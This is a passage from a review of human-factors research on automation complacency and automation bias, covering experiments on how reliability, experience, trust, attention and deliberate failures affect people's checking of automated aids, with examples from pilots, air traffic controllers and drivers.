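Jones (2007), in *Effect Of Repeated Function Allocation And Reliability On Automation Induced Monitoring Inefficiency*, studied a different kind of practice. Earlier researchers had tried returning an automated task to manual control for a while, hoping to improve monitoring once the automation resumed. Jones tested whether very short periods of manual control would be enough, and whether repeating them would keep performance up. The 54 students completed four 25-minute sessions with automation that was 30, 60 or 90 per cent reliable. For half of them, the monitoring task returned to manual control for five minutes after about 20 minutes of automation.

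During those five minutes, people detected more malfunctions and responded faster, but the improvement did not last once the automation was back on. Only nine people worked under each combination of conditions, so Jones could easily have missed a modest lasting benefit, and five minutes may be too short to produce one. The students could evidently recognise malfunctions when they had to do the job themselves, so lack of skill is a poor explanation for why they missed them at other times.

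### Five correct diagnoses or twenty

The main evidence against an effect of experience comes from the Berlin Institute of Technology. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) asked engineering students to supervise a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. The system normally kept oxygen, cabin pressure and three other conditions within limits automatically. When something broke, an alarm came on and a decision aid identified the fault, such as a blocked valve or a defective sensor. If the student confirmed the diagnosis, the aid carried out the repair.

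Before confirming a diagnosis, students could check it by opening readings of tank levels, flow rates and recent history, each of which stayed visible for ten seconds. Two to four readings were enough to verify most diagnoses. For the most complex faults, students also had to intervene in the system and see what happened. Meanwhile, they had to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon that appeared about twice a minute.

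Manzey and colleagues determined beforehand which readings people needed to check to verify each diagnosis, and the computer logged which ones they opened. This gave the researchers a separate record of checking and a standard to judge it by, both of which research on complacency often lacks.

In the second of their two experiments, 88 students practised on two separate days before the test session. The experimenters told them that the aid would be highly reliable but not perfect, and warned them to check its diagnoses. At the end of the session, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, after five correct ones in a row for half of the students and after 20 for the other half. In each half, some students had also seen a wrong diagnosis at the very start of the session. The experimenters told all the students to expect five 30-minute blocks, so they could not anticipate when the session would actually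 end.

The table gives the number of students who made a commission error by accepting the final wrong diagnosis.

| | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier failure | 6 of 22 (27.3%) | 3 of 22 (13.6%) | 9 of 44 (20.4%) |
| An earlier failure | 0 of 22 (0%) | 2 of 22 (9.1%) | 2 of 44 (4.5%) |
| All | 6 of 44 (13.6%) | 5 of 44 (11.4%) | 11 of 88 (12.5%) |

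Seeing four times as many correct diagnoses made no significant difference. Among students who had not seen a failure, those with the longer run of correct diagnoses made fewer errors, the opposite of what the claim predicts. However, the gap was three people, which could easily be chance.

The experiment recorded so few errors that it can rule out only a large effect. A rough 95 per cent confidence interval for the change in the error rate between five and 20 correct diagnoses runs from a fall of about 16 percentage points to a rise of 12. The data are compatible with a ten-point rise, which would matter a great deal in a control room.

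The conflict with Bailey and Scerbo may also be smaller than it looks, because the two teams gave people different tasks. In the life-support simulation, an alarm signalled when students should act, and the aid gave them a specific statement to check. In the flight simulation, people had to monitor displays that were nearly always normal and decide for themselves when to look. Experience might weaken monitoring (looking without a prompt) well before it affects judgement (checking a statement after an alarm). Nobody has shown this directly, since that would take an experiment with both tasks.

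### Two feedback loops

Manzey and colleagues had expected experience to work through two feedback loops that pull in opposite directions.

The positive loop, so called because it reinforces itself, begins when the aid gives a correct diagnosis. The user trusts it a little more and checks the next diagnosis a little less carefully. If that one is also correct, the lighter check has saved time without doing harm, so the user has reason to check as lightly the next time, or even more lightly. After enough repetitions, the user could end up barely checking at all without ever deciding to stop. Luedtke and Moebus had described a similar process in 2005 as "learned carelessness".

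The negative loop begins when the user discovers a failure. Trust falls, and the user goes back to checking properly. Manzey and colleagues predicted that this loop would be much stronger than the other, because earlier work, including experiments by John Lee and Neville Moray in 1992, had found that even a single failure could considerably reduce trust.

A system's reliability affects both loops, because a more reliable system supplies more of the successes that relax people and fewer of the failures that alert them. If each output is correct with probability *r*, independently of the others, the chance that a user has met no failure after *n* cases is

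*P* = *r*<sup>*n*</sup>.

At the 87.5 per cent reliability of the 1993 experiments, only about 7 per cent of users would get through 20 cases without a failure. At 99 per cent reliability, 82 per cent would. At 99.9 per cent, more than a third would have had no failure even after 1,000 cases. Among people with equally long experience of a very reliable system, luck can therefore determine who has had a failure, which is the difference that matters most to the negative loop.

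The formula counts all failures, but the negative loop depends only on those the user discovers. A user who accepts a wrong output and never learns of the error experiences it as another success, which is especially likely if they have stopped checking. The positive loop can therefore continue even when the system fails fairly often, as long as the user doesn't discover the failures.

### What happened to trust and checking

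The trust ratings fitted the theory well. Manzey and colleagues asked students to rate their trust in the aid on a ten-point scale, and hid this question among others about the rest of the equipment. In the group that received 20 correct diagnoses before any failure, trust started fairly high and rose over the first three blocks. After the failure at the end, it dropped slightly below its starting level.

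The students whose aid failed at the outset lost trust sharply, and their trust was still reduced after five correct diagnoses. Their ratings recovered slowly over the next ten but never reached those of the other group. When the aid failed again, trust fell by less than it had the first time. Manzey and colleagues estimate that making up for the early failure took about 20 correct diagnoses. That figure is approximate because the last rating before the second failure came after only 15.

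Checking followed a different pattern. Students who had experienced an early failure opened 97.4 per cent of the necessary readings, compared with 92.0 per cent for the other students. This gap persisted through all four blocks, and checking did not decline significantly in either group. By the end, the students with an early failure had regained much of their trust in the aid but still opened almost all the necessary readings.

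The group with less trust checked more, which supports a link between trust and checking. But during long runs of correct diagnoses, trust rose in both groups while checking stayed the same. This counts against a link so close that people check less with each small rise in trust.

The instructions may have led the students to check more often than they normally would. They had just learned to verify every diagnosis, knew they were in an experiment, and could do most checks in a few clicks. A two-hour session may also be too short for the positive loop to develop.

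The first experiment in the same paper offers another explanation: people drop the checks they don't strictly need. Of the 56 students in it, 42 had one of three versions of the aid. Over three 40-minute blocks, with six correct diagnoses in each, they looked at fewer and fewer of the readings useful for verifying a diagnosis, but kept opening about 93.5 per cent of the strictly necessary ones. They had become more efficient, but a researcher who counted every reading without first working out which ones mattered would have recorded growing complacency.

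However, students checked complex faults less thoroughly. They opened 97.6 per cent of the necessary information when two readings were enough to verify a diagnosis, but completed 91.1 per cent of the steps for the most complex faults. The group with the most automated aid, which carried out repairs by itself, skipped the most steps on those faults. They tended to look at the readings but leave out the hands-on interventions. This fits Bailey and Scerbo's finding that people monitor worst when monitoring takes the most thought, though it shows an effect of effort, not experience.

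Checking did not guarantee a correct decision either. The aid gave its first wrong diagnosis after 18 correct ones. Of the 42 students, 18 accepted it, and 11 of those had opened every necessary reading, apparently without noticing what the readings showed. Of the 14 students who worked without an aid, 13 identified the same fault correctly.

Even with that failure included, students working with the aid did better than students working alone. Aided students got close to 100 per cent of the other 18 faults right at the first attempt, while unaided students averaged about 91 per cent. With the final fault included, the figures are roughly 98 and 91 per cent. These figures treat every fault as equally dangerous.

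### When experience lowers trust

Trust can fall with experience, even before the user meets a dramatic failure. In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, the researchers varied an automated aid's reliability over several blocks and gave participants immediate feedback on how well they performed with it. Trust fell in both groups and did not track changes in the aid's reliability, though the aid's initial reliability did affect how much participants trusted it.

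Performance followed reliability more closely, with people doing better when the aid was more reliable. The researchers point out that earlier experiments had not given this kind of feedback. Feedback might lower trust because it reveals small errors that people would otherwise overlook. If so, the positive loop depends partly on people not hearing about mistakes. The experiment cannot confirm this because it had no comparison group that received no feedback.

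Many real users get no feedback on how accurate their system is. A ship's officer who follows a position display for a whole voyage and arrives safely does not learn how far off the display was along the way.

### The first failure and later ones

In the life-support experiment, students who had already seen the aid fail were much less likely to accept the final wrong diagnosis (4.5 per cent, against 20.4 per cent for the others). Manzey and colleagues measured this first-failure effect fairly cleanly by comparing different students at the same point in the session, when both groups had just seen the same number of correct diagnoses. If they had compared each person's first failure with later ones, practice alone might have explained any improvement.

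The difference was statistically significant, but it is based on 11 errors, split nine to two. A split of eight to three would not have been significant. The checking data make the result more credible, because the students who had experienced a failure also opened more of the necessary readings in every block, well before the final test.

Other researchers disagree about how general the first-failure effect is. Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman found the effect in a 2007 experiment on command and control decisions, while Wickens and colleagues found none in 2000. Experiencing failures also does not always keep people alert. In the 1993 experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, the constant-reliability group encountered failures in every block and still missed most of them.

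One likely reason for the contrast is that users were more likely to find out about failures in the life-support simulation. A student who accepted a wrong diagnosis there soon found out, because the warning light stayed red and the student had to control the affected part of the system by hand until they ordered the right repair. In the 1993 simulation, an unnoticed fault cleared itself after ten seconds, so a participant who missed it suffered no consequence and might never have known it had occurred. If so, the constant-reliability group noticed far fewer failures than the experimenters had planted.

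People might also learn different things from a failure they notice. They might learn that the aid can fail, which would affect how often they check it. They might learn to recognise that kind of failure, which would help little with other kinds. Or the failure might only frighten them for a while. Students checked the aid more often after an early failure, which fits the idea that they learned it could fail. It doesn't show that they would have coped with a different kind of failure, such as an alarm that never came on.

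### Training with deliberate failures

If experiencing a failure makes people more careful, trainers can deliberately expose them to one. Bahner, Hueper and Manzey tested this in 2008 with an earlier version of the life-support task, in which some participants saw the aid fail during training. When the aid later gave a wrong diagnosis, 21 per cent of all participants followed it. Most of them had not verified the aid's diagnoses properly, and the tendency to verify poorly was stronger among those who had not seen the aid fail in training.

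In a similar study that Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey published in the same year, 75 per cent of participants made commission errors. A range from 21 to 75 per cent on closely related tasks suggests that the rate depends heavily on details such as the particular fault and how people were trained. No single one of these percentages should be taken as the rate at which people follow bad advice. Comparisons between groups in the same experiment are more trustworthy.

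Deliberately showing people failures seems to have an effect beyond that of a verbal warning. Manzey and colleagues warned all of their students that the aid was imperfect, but a fifth of those who had not seen it fail still accepted the first wrong diagnosis. In the air traffic control experiment described above, Bowden and colleagues showed that what people are told can change how well they detect a failure. However, they told participants to expect different levels of reliability, which gives people much more to act on than a general caution that a system is "not perfect".

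Students who had met an early failure took more care, but they did not take significantly longer than the others to verify diagnoses. A trainer could not assume the same in work where a proper check takes ten minutes or a phone call. Failures in training could also lead to disuse by putting people off a good system. This worry is reasonable because trust fell sharply after one early failure, but checking and trust recovered at such different rates that low trust need not mean people stop using the aid.

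It is unclear how long the benefit lasts. The extra checking continued over four blocks. But none of the 22 students who had seen only five correct diagnoses since the early failure made a commission error, while two of the 22 who had seen 20 did. Two people are too few to show that the benefit was fading, but it may have been.

To prepare people for failures that set off no alarm, trainers would also have to include some in their exercises and make sure people found out about any they missed. If every failure in an exercise set off an alarm, people could learn to wait for one, as the officers of the Royal Majesty seem to have learned to do from earlier GPS faults.

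### Hours and years

Long experience in these experiments means hours of use. Students in the longest condition of the second life-support experiment worked for two hours after their practice days, whereas the Royal Majesty had carried its GPS for years. Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that they had to fit effects that normally develop over months and years into a couple of hours, and that it is difficult to judge how this changed the size of the effects.

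The positive loop would have much longer to run in a real job. If each uneventful week reduces checking a little, the effect could be too small to notice in an afternoon but serious after two years. But people who use a system for years also have more chances to encounter failures, hear about them from colleagues, and learn when the system performs badly. Both processes are hard to reproduce in a laboratory, so studies of people who have used a system for weeks or months are especially valuable.

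Long use of automation may also leave people less able to do the work themselves. At the end of their first experiment, Manzey and colleagues took the aid away and compared students' performance with how they had done at the start. Students whose aid had only given a diagnosis or recommended actions had become considerably better at keeping oxygen within limits, while those whose aid had carried out the actions had become slightly worse. All three groups had become quicker at identifying faults, so the last group had declined only in the part of the job that the aid had done entirely for them. The effect was small, and the students had gone only two hours without practising a new skill, which is different from going years without practising a familiar one. But if the effect grows with time, someone with long experience of a system could notice a failure promptly and then handle it badly.

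Years of service are therefore a crude measure of the experience that seems to matter. Two controllers may each have used the same reliable system for five years, but one has never seen it fail and the other once caught a serious error. The life-support results suggest that the second would check the system more carefully. Their employer would learn more by asking what failures each had seen and how they discovered them than by counting their hours of use.

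## Trust and attention as explanations

Trust is the usual explanation for why people miss automation failures, but competing work and the rarity of failures could also be causes. For trust to be the cause, it must rise with reliability and experience, and people who trust a system more must monitor it worse. There is fairly good evidence that reliability raises trust, but much weaker evidence that trust harms monitoring.

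### Trust in simulated process plants

In two experiments, published in 1992 and 1994, John Lee and Neville Moray studied how trust develops. Participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and could control its pumps by hand or leave them to automatic controllers. In the 1992 experiment, trust rose steadily while the plant worked well, fell when a fault occurred, and then recovered.

Lee and Moray modeled trust with an equation in which current trust depends on trust a moment earlier, how well the plant is performing, and whether a fault has occurred. Because trust carries over, it can stay low after a fault even when the plant is working properly again, and it can stay high for a while after a plant with a good record begins to deteriorate.

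The 1994 experiment also examined people's confidence in their own manual control. People tended to use the automatic controllers when they trusted the controllers more than themselves, and to take over when they trusted themselves more. Two people with the same trust in a system may therefore rely on it very differently if their self-confidence differs.

Bonnie Muir and Moray used a similar plant in experiments published in 1996. People's trust depended mainly on how competent they thought the automation was, and changed very little with experience. Any sign of incompetence lowered trust, even an error that didn't affect the plant's overall performance. Distrust of one function of a component spread to its other functions, but not to separate components.

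Lee and Moray's participants came to trust the plant more over time, while Muir and Moray's mostly did not. Both results make sense if experience changes people's trust only when they learn something new about the system's competence. An operator who can tell from the first few runs how well a pump works has little reason to revise that opinion after 50 more.

Comparisons between systems are more straightforward. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, people gave a highly reliable aid an average trust rating of 3.14 and a less reliable one 2.30, a large difference relative to how much individual ratings varied. Making the advice more transparent cut the time people took to reach correct decisions by about a quarter but did not change their trust, so people can evidently change how they use an aid without trusting it any more or less.

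### A model built from successes and failures

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, proposed a simple model of how trust changes from one case to the next. It applies to any system whose output turns out to be either right or wrong. Trust is

*T* = α / (α + β),

where α represents good experience with the system and β represents bad experience. Their starting values reflect the person's attitude before using it. Each success adds an amount *w*<sub>s</sub> to α, and each failure adds *w*<sub>f</sub> to β. (In the full model, trust is a probability distribution between 0 and 1, and this formula gives its mean.)

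Suppose, using invented numbers, that α and β both start at 2, each success adds 1 to α and each failure adds 5 to β. Trust begins at 0.5. After 20 successes, α is 22 and trust is 22/24, or 0.92. A single failure then raises β to 7, and trust drops to 22/29, or 0.76. Trust returns to 0.92 when α reaches 77, which takes 55 more successes.

In general, the number of successes needed to make up for one failure is

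*N* = (α × *w*<sub>f</sub>) / (β × *w*<sub>s</sub>),

with α and β taken just before the failure. If the user in the example had seen 200 successes instead of 20, the failure would have reduced trust only from 0.99 to 0.97, but making up for it would have taken 505 successes. Long experience therefore makes trust steadier in this model. A veteran's opinion hardly moves after one failure, which is reasonable if the failure was a fluke and dangerous if it was the first sign that the system had changed.

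Real people may react more strongly to a failure. In the second life-support experiment by Manzey and colleagues, one failure after 20 correct diagnoses pushed trust slightly below its starting level. With the invented numbers, trust would still have been well above that level.

If the system's reliability *r* stays constant, trust eventually settles at

*T* = *r* × *w*<sub>s</sub> / (*r* × *w*<sub>s</sub> + (1 − *r*) × *w*<sub>f</sub>).

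Trust settles at the system's reliability if successes and failures count equally, and below it if failures count more. The following levels assume that failures count five times as much as successes, as in the example.

| Reliability | Level at which trust settles |
|---|---|
| 70% | 0.32 |
| 80% | 0.44 |
| 90% | 0.64 |
| 99% | 0.95 |

A user who starts with a trust level of 0.5 will come to trust an 80 per cent reliable aid less than on the first day, and a 99 per cent reliable one much more. With these numbers, trust rises only if the aid is more than about 83 per cent reliable. Whether experience raises trust therefore depends on how reliable the system is compared with what the user expected.

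Guo and Yang tested the model on data from 39 people who looked for threats in images from four simulated drones. The drones' threat detection was 70, 80 or 90 per cent reliable, and participants rated their trust after each of 100 trials. For most participants, failures did have a larger effect on trust than successes. The model's typical prediction error (root mean square) was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 for a version of Lee and Moray's equation that used the same information.

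The test was fairly easy for the model because it learned from each person's first ten ratings and then received another real rating every ten trials. When it received one only every 25 trials, the error rose to 0.085.

The model also did not fit everyone. Guo and Yang called people whose trust swung much more widely than the model predicted "oscillators", and the four participants who almost always reported very low trust "disbelievers". They called the people who fitted the model "Bayesian decision makers". Chung and Yang (2024), in *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*, found the same three types among 130 people working with a less reliable threat detector. Average trust can therefore rise with experience even when some people's trust never does.

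### When reliability changes

The model assumes that reliability is constant and that users see at once whether each output was right. Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues (2024), in *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability*, tested what happens to trust when neither assumption holds. In their first experiment, 98 people judged whether images contained more blue or more orange. The two colours were split 51 to 49, and each image was shown for only 1.2 seconds. An automated aid recommended an answer for each image.

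Over 300 trials, the aid's reliability rose from 50 to 100 per cent in six steps for 53 participants and fell from 100 to 50 per cent for the other 45. The experimenters told everyone that the aid's accuracy could vary, but never told them whether an answer had been right. Participants rated their trust every ten trials.

When the aid got worse, trust started high and declined after a delay. But trust also declined steadily when the aid got better, and it did not recover even in the last 50 trials, when the aid made no mistakes. In a second experiment, 49 people used an aid whose reliability rose from 70 to 100 per cent by the fourth of six blocks. Their trust rose over those four blocks and then levelled off.

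Rittenberg and colleagues concluded that trust is hard to restore once people have used a very unreliable system. They may well be right, but their comparison of the two starting points is weaker than it looks. They recruited the 70 per cent group later, so participants were not randomly assigned to a starting level. In the first block, this group even trusted its aid less than the other group trusted an aid that was right only half the time.

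The lack of feedback may explain part of the decline. In Guo and Yang's model, a run of perfect outputs can only raise trust, but these participants could not see that the outputs were perfect. They could only compare the aid's answers with their own. If a person is right with probability *a*, the aid is right with probability *r*, and their errors are independent, they agree with probability

*A* = *ra* + (1 − *r*)(1 − *a*).

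Someone who is right 70 per cent of the time will agree with a 50 per cent reliable aid on half the trials and with a perfect aid on 70 per cent of them, so even the perfect aid will seem wrong three times in ten. For someone who is right 90 per cent of the time, agreement would rise from 50 to 90 per cent, which is much easier to notice. This may be why reliability affected trust more among people with higher self-confidence, if they were also better at judging colours.

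In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, trust did not follow the aid's reliability even when the 80 participants received feedback on a similar task. Those who began with the reliable aid trusted it more throughout. The paper's discussion mentions a fall in trust in both groups, but its analysis found no significant change from block to block, so it is safer to conclude that trust stayed level.

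The lasting gap between these groups is a problem for Guo and Yang's model. By the end, the aid had given both groups 225 correct recommendations and 75 wrong ones. The model keeps only running totals, so if the groups began with similar attitudes, it predicts that they would end with the same trust, whatever order the failures came in. Early experience seems to have counted for more than later experience, as Langer's idea of premature cognitive commitment would predict.

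### Reliance can change while trust stays level

Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, used the colour task to measure trust and reliance separately. Their 80 participants gave their own answer, then saw the aid's recommendation and could change it. The researchers counted how often participants switched to the aid's answer when it differed from their own.

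Trust did not change significantly in either group. Switching rates rose in the group whose aid improved and fell in the group whose aid got worse. Neither trend was statistically significant alone, but the difference between them was. The accuracy of people's final answers also rose and fell with the aid's reliability.

Holland and colleagues saw this as evidence that reliance can change independently of trust. Reliance may change even when people don't notice that the aid has changed. As an aid improves, the user is wrong in a larger share of their disagreements with it. Someone who is right 70 per cent of the time is wrong in 30 per cent of their disagreements with a 50 per cent reliable aid, and in all of their disagreements with a perfect one. People are probably less sure of their wrong answers and more willing to give them up, so they could follow the better aid more often without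 changing their opinion of it.

### Does trust make people monitor less?

Muir and Moray found some direct support for this part of the claim, since people monitored the automation less when they trusted it more. But the quality of the automation could explain both the trust and the monitoring. A pump that delivers the wrong flow gives people reason to distrust it and to watch it. Trust and monitoring would then be related even if people used only the flow readings to decide where to look. It may also be sensible to look less often at a pump that works well.

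Bagheri and Jamieson's 2004 experiment is harder to reconcile with the claim that higher trust causes people to miss failures. Participants whose automation had constant reliability detected failures less well as a result, but they did not report trusting it more than the other participants did. The experiment does not rule trust out, because a questionnaire can miss a real difference in attitude.

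Lee and See reviewed research on trust in automation in 2004 and found no convincing link between trust and complacent monitoring. Bailey and Scerbo later found that the most trusting people monitored worst, but this pattern appeared only when they pooled data from two experiments.

Chung and Yang provide some newer evidence from a task in which checking the automation took time away from other work. In each ten-second trial, participants used a joystick to keep a drifting circle on target while an automated detector announced either "Danger" or "Clear". To check the detector against the drone images, they had to leave the tracking display and wait half a second for the image display to load. Tracking was worth up to ten points a trial, and finding threats was worth up to five.

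The disbelievers were the least likely to follow the detector without checking. Chung and Yang sorted people into types by their trust ratings alone, so the sorting itself did not create this difference in behaviour. However, disbelievers also tended to score higher on neuroticism and to expect less of the technology before they used it. A generally cautious person might give low trust ratings and check more, without the low trust causing the checking.

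A single trust rating may also be too crude to predict when people check an aid's messages. Chung and Yang's least reliable detector was right in 62 of 100 trials, but "Clear" was right 54 times out of 56 and "Danger" only eight times out of 44. A participant who accepted every "Clear" and checked every "Danger" would have been using the detector sensibly, and could honestly have reported either high or low trust, depending on which message they had in mind.

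Even if reliability raises trust and trust harms monitoring, reliability's effect on monitoring through trust could be small. The trust difference in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5 between reliability and trust. Suppose the correlation between trust and failure detection were −0.2 (an invented figure) among people using equally reliable systems. Reliability's effect on detection through trust would then be roughly 0.5 × −0.2, or −0.1, which would account for about 1 per cent of the variation in detection. A large effect of reliability on missed failures would require a much stronger link between trust and monitoring, or another cause.

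### Attention under competing demands

In their 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey argued that complacency arises when manual tasks compete with an automated task for attention, and people give more of it to the manual tasks. How far attention shifts depends on the person, the workload, and how reliable and consistent the automation is. Trust is one of several things that can influence where attention goes.

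Parasuraman and Manzey applied the same idea to automation bias. They argued that many people who show this bias may never have taken in the information that contradicts the aid. Researchers had mostly treated the bias as a fault in judgement, in which people have that information but give it too little weight. If Parasuraman and Manzey are right, omission errors and commission errors can both result from a lack of attention.

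The attentional account explains why people in the 1993 experiments caught nearly all the automation failures when they had only the gauges to watch. An explanation of complacency based only on trust would have to add that trust does little harm unless people are busy. But the two explanations are compatible. A lack of attention explains how someone misses a failure, and trust might explain why their attention was elsewhere.

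Like complacency, inattention has to be measured separately from the failures it is meant to explain. Several researchers have done this by recording where air traffic controllers and other people look.

Gaze direction is an incomplete measure of attention, though. In 1997, Duley and colleagues superimposed the automated gauges on the tracking display, and people still missed automation failures with both in view. This was a stricter test than moving the gauges to the centre of the screen, as Singh and colleagues had done, because people no longer had to look away from their manual task to see them.

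### Looking without noticing

In the first life-support experiment by Manzey and colleagues, 11 of the 18 students who accepted the aid's wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to tell that it was wrong.

Lack of knowledge is an unlikely explanation. All the students had passed a test on how to identify and manage the faults, and the readings clearly contradicted the aid's diagnosis. Nearly all the students who worked without an aid also diagnosed the same fault correctly.

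The amount of help the aid gave also did not significantly affect whether students accepted the wrong diagnosis. When the aid only named the fault, 43 per cent accepted it, compared with 50 per cent when the aid also listed what to do and 36 per cent when it carried out the repair as well. Each group had 14 students, so these differences amount to one or two people.

While the aid was right, the students who caught the error and those who missed it spent about the same time on each reading. When it was wrong, those who caught the error slowed down sharply, while those who missed it went through the readings at their usual pace. Manzey and colleagues called this "looking-but-not-seeing" and compared it to inattentional blindness, in which people fail to notice something they are looking at because their attention is elsewhere.

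The timing alone does not prove that inattention caused the errors. Anyone who notices a contradiction will stop to study it, so the extra time may be a result of noticing the problem. Before the aid failed, a supervisor could not have used the time students spent on each reading to predict which of them would miss the error.

In the second experiment, the researchers stopped the simulation as soon as each student had accepted or rejected the final wrong diagnosis, and asked the student what they had checked and seen. Of the 11 students who accepted it, six had not checked everything necessary. Four of the other five could not correctly report what they had looked at, and only one knew that the readings contradicted the aid. Among the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis, four had trouble recalling what they had checked.

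Three of the students who misremembered said that the nitrogen flow had been at its standard level, as it would have been if the aid had been right. It had actually been much lower. They may have barely taken in the reading and later inferred the level from the aid's diagnosis, or they may have seen what they expected to see. Manzey and colleagues favour inattention, but questions asked afterwards cannot show which happened, especially with so few people.

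Trust might have contributed by leading the students to expect the readings to confirm the diagnosis. Manzey and colleagues compared trust between groups with different experience of failure, but did not report whether the students who accepted the wrong diagnosis had trusted the aid more than those who rejected it. That comparison would have tested the role of trust more directly.

These errors limit what a rule requiring checks can achieve. A shipping company can require officers to open a second position display every hour, and its records may show that they always do. But officers who have come to treat the check as a formality could look at two different positions and not notice the difference. Requiring them to write down both positions and the distance between them would at least make them use the information.

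### Rare failures without any trust

People also miss rare events when they have no automated system to trust. Vigilance researchers have long known that people detect a smaller share of signals when signals are rare. In a 2005 experiment modelled on baggage screening, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had people search images for target objects. Participants missed about 7 per cent of the targets when half the images contained one, but about 30 per cent when only one image in 100 did.

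Some of this loss would occur even in a perfectly attentive observer. In signal detection theory, the evidence for a failure is a noisy quantity that tends to be higher when there is a failure, and the observer reports a failure when the evidence passes a threshold. If failures are rare, most weak signs of trouble are false alarms, so an observer who wants to minimize errors should require stronger evidence.

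In the standard version of the theory, the best threshold is

*c* = *d*/2 + ln((1 − *p*) / *p*) / *d*,

where *p* is the probability of a failure and *d* measures how clearly failures stand out from normal operation. The observer then detects a share Φ(*d* − *c*) of the failures, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table shows the results for *d* = 2, a value chosen for illustration, when misses and false alarms are equally costly.

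| Share of cases with a failure | Share of failures detected |
|---|---|
| 50% | 84% |
| 10% | 46% |
| 1% | 10% |

This observer looks equally carefully in all three rows and is equally able to tell a failure from normal operation. Only the amount of evidence required changes. But if a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold when failures occur in 1 per cent of cases is the same as in the top row, and the observer should again catch 84 per cent of them. The rarity of failures therefore does not justify a high threshold when a miss could put a ship aground.

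The theory suits tasks in which people examine every case and decide whether something is wrong. It applies less well to the 1993 gauges, where people could miss a fault because they never looked. Rare faults could also make people look less often, since someone who seldom finds anything wrong on a display has less reason to check it again.

Rarity and trust partly overlap as explanations. A user who believes that a system fails once in 100 cases expects it to perform well, which is close to the usual definition of trust. A researcher could separate them by showing two groups the same displays with equally rare faults. One group would believe that an automated system corrects most faults before they appear, and the other would believe that the equipment rarely breaks down. If the first group missed more faults, rarity could not explain the difference. The researcher could then test whether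 the people who trusted the automation most also missed the most faults.

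## Pilots, controllers and drivers

Most participants in these experiments were students or other volunteers who had practised an unfamiliar task for a few hours. The results might not apply to a working cockpit or control room, where people have much more task expertise and use the same system for months or years. Studies of pilots and controllers mainly test the effect of task expertise, while field trials with drivers come closer to testing the effect of experience with a system.

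### Pilots

In 1998, Indramani Singh and colleagues tested pilots on the standard flight simulation, which has automated gauges. Like non-pilots, the pilots became complacent, but they caught more of the automation's failures.

The automation was new to everyone, so the two groups differed in task expertise but not in system experience. Expertise seems to have improved detection without removing the effect. Pilots learn to scan their instruments in a regular pattern, and they may have found the tracking task easier, which would have left them more attention for the gauges. People who become pilots may also be better at such tasks before training.

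The simulation gave pilots little chance to use what they knew about aircraft. In a real engine, a fault often shows up in several readings at once, and a pilot who knows how the readings are related can spot it early. In the simulation, only one pointer moved at a time, and there was no physical reason for the movement.

In 2001, Scott Galster and Parasuraman used more realistic equipment to test private pilots qualified to fly on instruments. The pilots used an engine indication and crew alerting system, which many airliners have to monitor the engines and display a message when something goes wrong. They detected fewer engine malfunctions with this system than when they monitored the engines themselves. Although they were skilled at flying, most of them probably had little experience with the system because light aircraft rarely have one.

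Airline pilots are more likely to have both kinds of experience. In 1998, Kathleen Mosier and colleagues tested some in a simulator with a highly automated cockpit. When the system displayed a false engine-fire message, every pilot who received it shut down the engine, although the other engine indications were normal. About two-thirds later remembered at least one sign of fire that had not been there, much as some students in the life-support experiment misremembered the nitrogen flow. Professional skill did not prevent commission errors. But the experiment did not compare pilots new to these cockpits with pilots who had used them for years, so it cannot show whether long use contributed.

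Pilots' attention may depend more on what they have to do than on how much of the flying is automated. Stephen Casner and Jonathan Schooler found no significant correlation between the level of automation and how often pilots reported that their minds had wandered. But pilots' minds wandered more when they were not interacting with the aircraft's systems.

Long service may also teach pilots to guard against complacency. In *Trust but Verify*, an article in the Flight Safety Foundation's magazine, Bhana (2010) reports that experienced airline pilots have developed strategies for doing so. The claim is reasonable, but pilots can sincerely describe good habits that they don't always follow. Testing it would require a record of what they check on ordinary flights.

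### Controllers with a conflict probe

Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, tested experienced, fully qualified air traffic controllers in a simulation of "Free Flight", a proposed arrangement in which pilots would choose more of their own routes and share responsibility for keeping aircraft apart. Traffic would be less predictable, so controllers would need more help to spot conflicts. The decision aid was a conflict probe, which predicts aircraft's paths and warns if any aircraft would come too close to each other.

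In the first experiment, the probe worked reliably, and the controllers performed better and had lower mental workload with it than without it. In the second, the probe was imperfect, and more controllers missed one conflict when the probe failed to report it than when they worked manually. The controllers who missed it had looked at the radar less.

A test built around one failure cannot show whether such a probe would improve joint performance, because that depends on how often the probe fails and how many conflicts controllers would miss without it.

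Controllers who missed the conflict had looked at the radar less, which supports the attentional account. This finding alone could mean that careful controllers both look more and catch more. But controllers also caught the conflict more often without the aid, and differences in carefulness are less likely to explain that.

These skilled traffic controllers showed an effect that Thackray and Touchstone had mostly failed to find among students. The students had to keep reading the radar with or without an aid. Whether a person's other duties keep them looking at the right display may therefore matter more than their skill.

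The controllers were experts at their job but had no long experience with this aid, which was designed for a future system. People can evidently begin to miss failures soon after they start using an aid. These experiments cannot show whether controllers would do better or worse after using this aid for five years.

### Drivers who must take over

Most adults who take part in driving studies have driven for years but have little or no experience with the automation. In a simulator study published in 1999 by Dick de Waard and colleagues, 20 people drove an ordinary car and also rode in one that used an automated highway system. The automated car either led a platoon or travelled within it, one second or a quarter of a second behind the vehicle ahead.

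During one ride at the head of the platoon, the system failed to respond to an emergency, and the driver had to take over to avoid ending up 10 centimetres from another vehicle. De Waard later reported in a lecture that half of the drivers never responded, while the other half responded at different times, in groups of 5, 30 and 15 per cent of all the drivers. Parasuraman and Manzey reported in their 2010 review that 14 per cent responded too late. This is probably the last group, which would be three of the 20 drivers.

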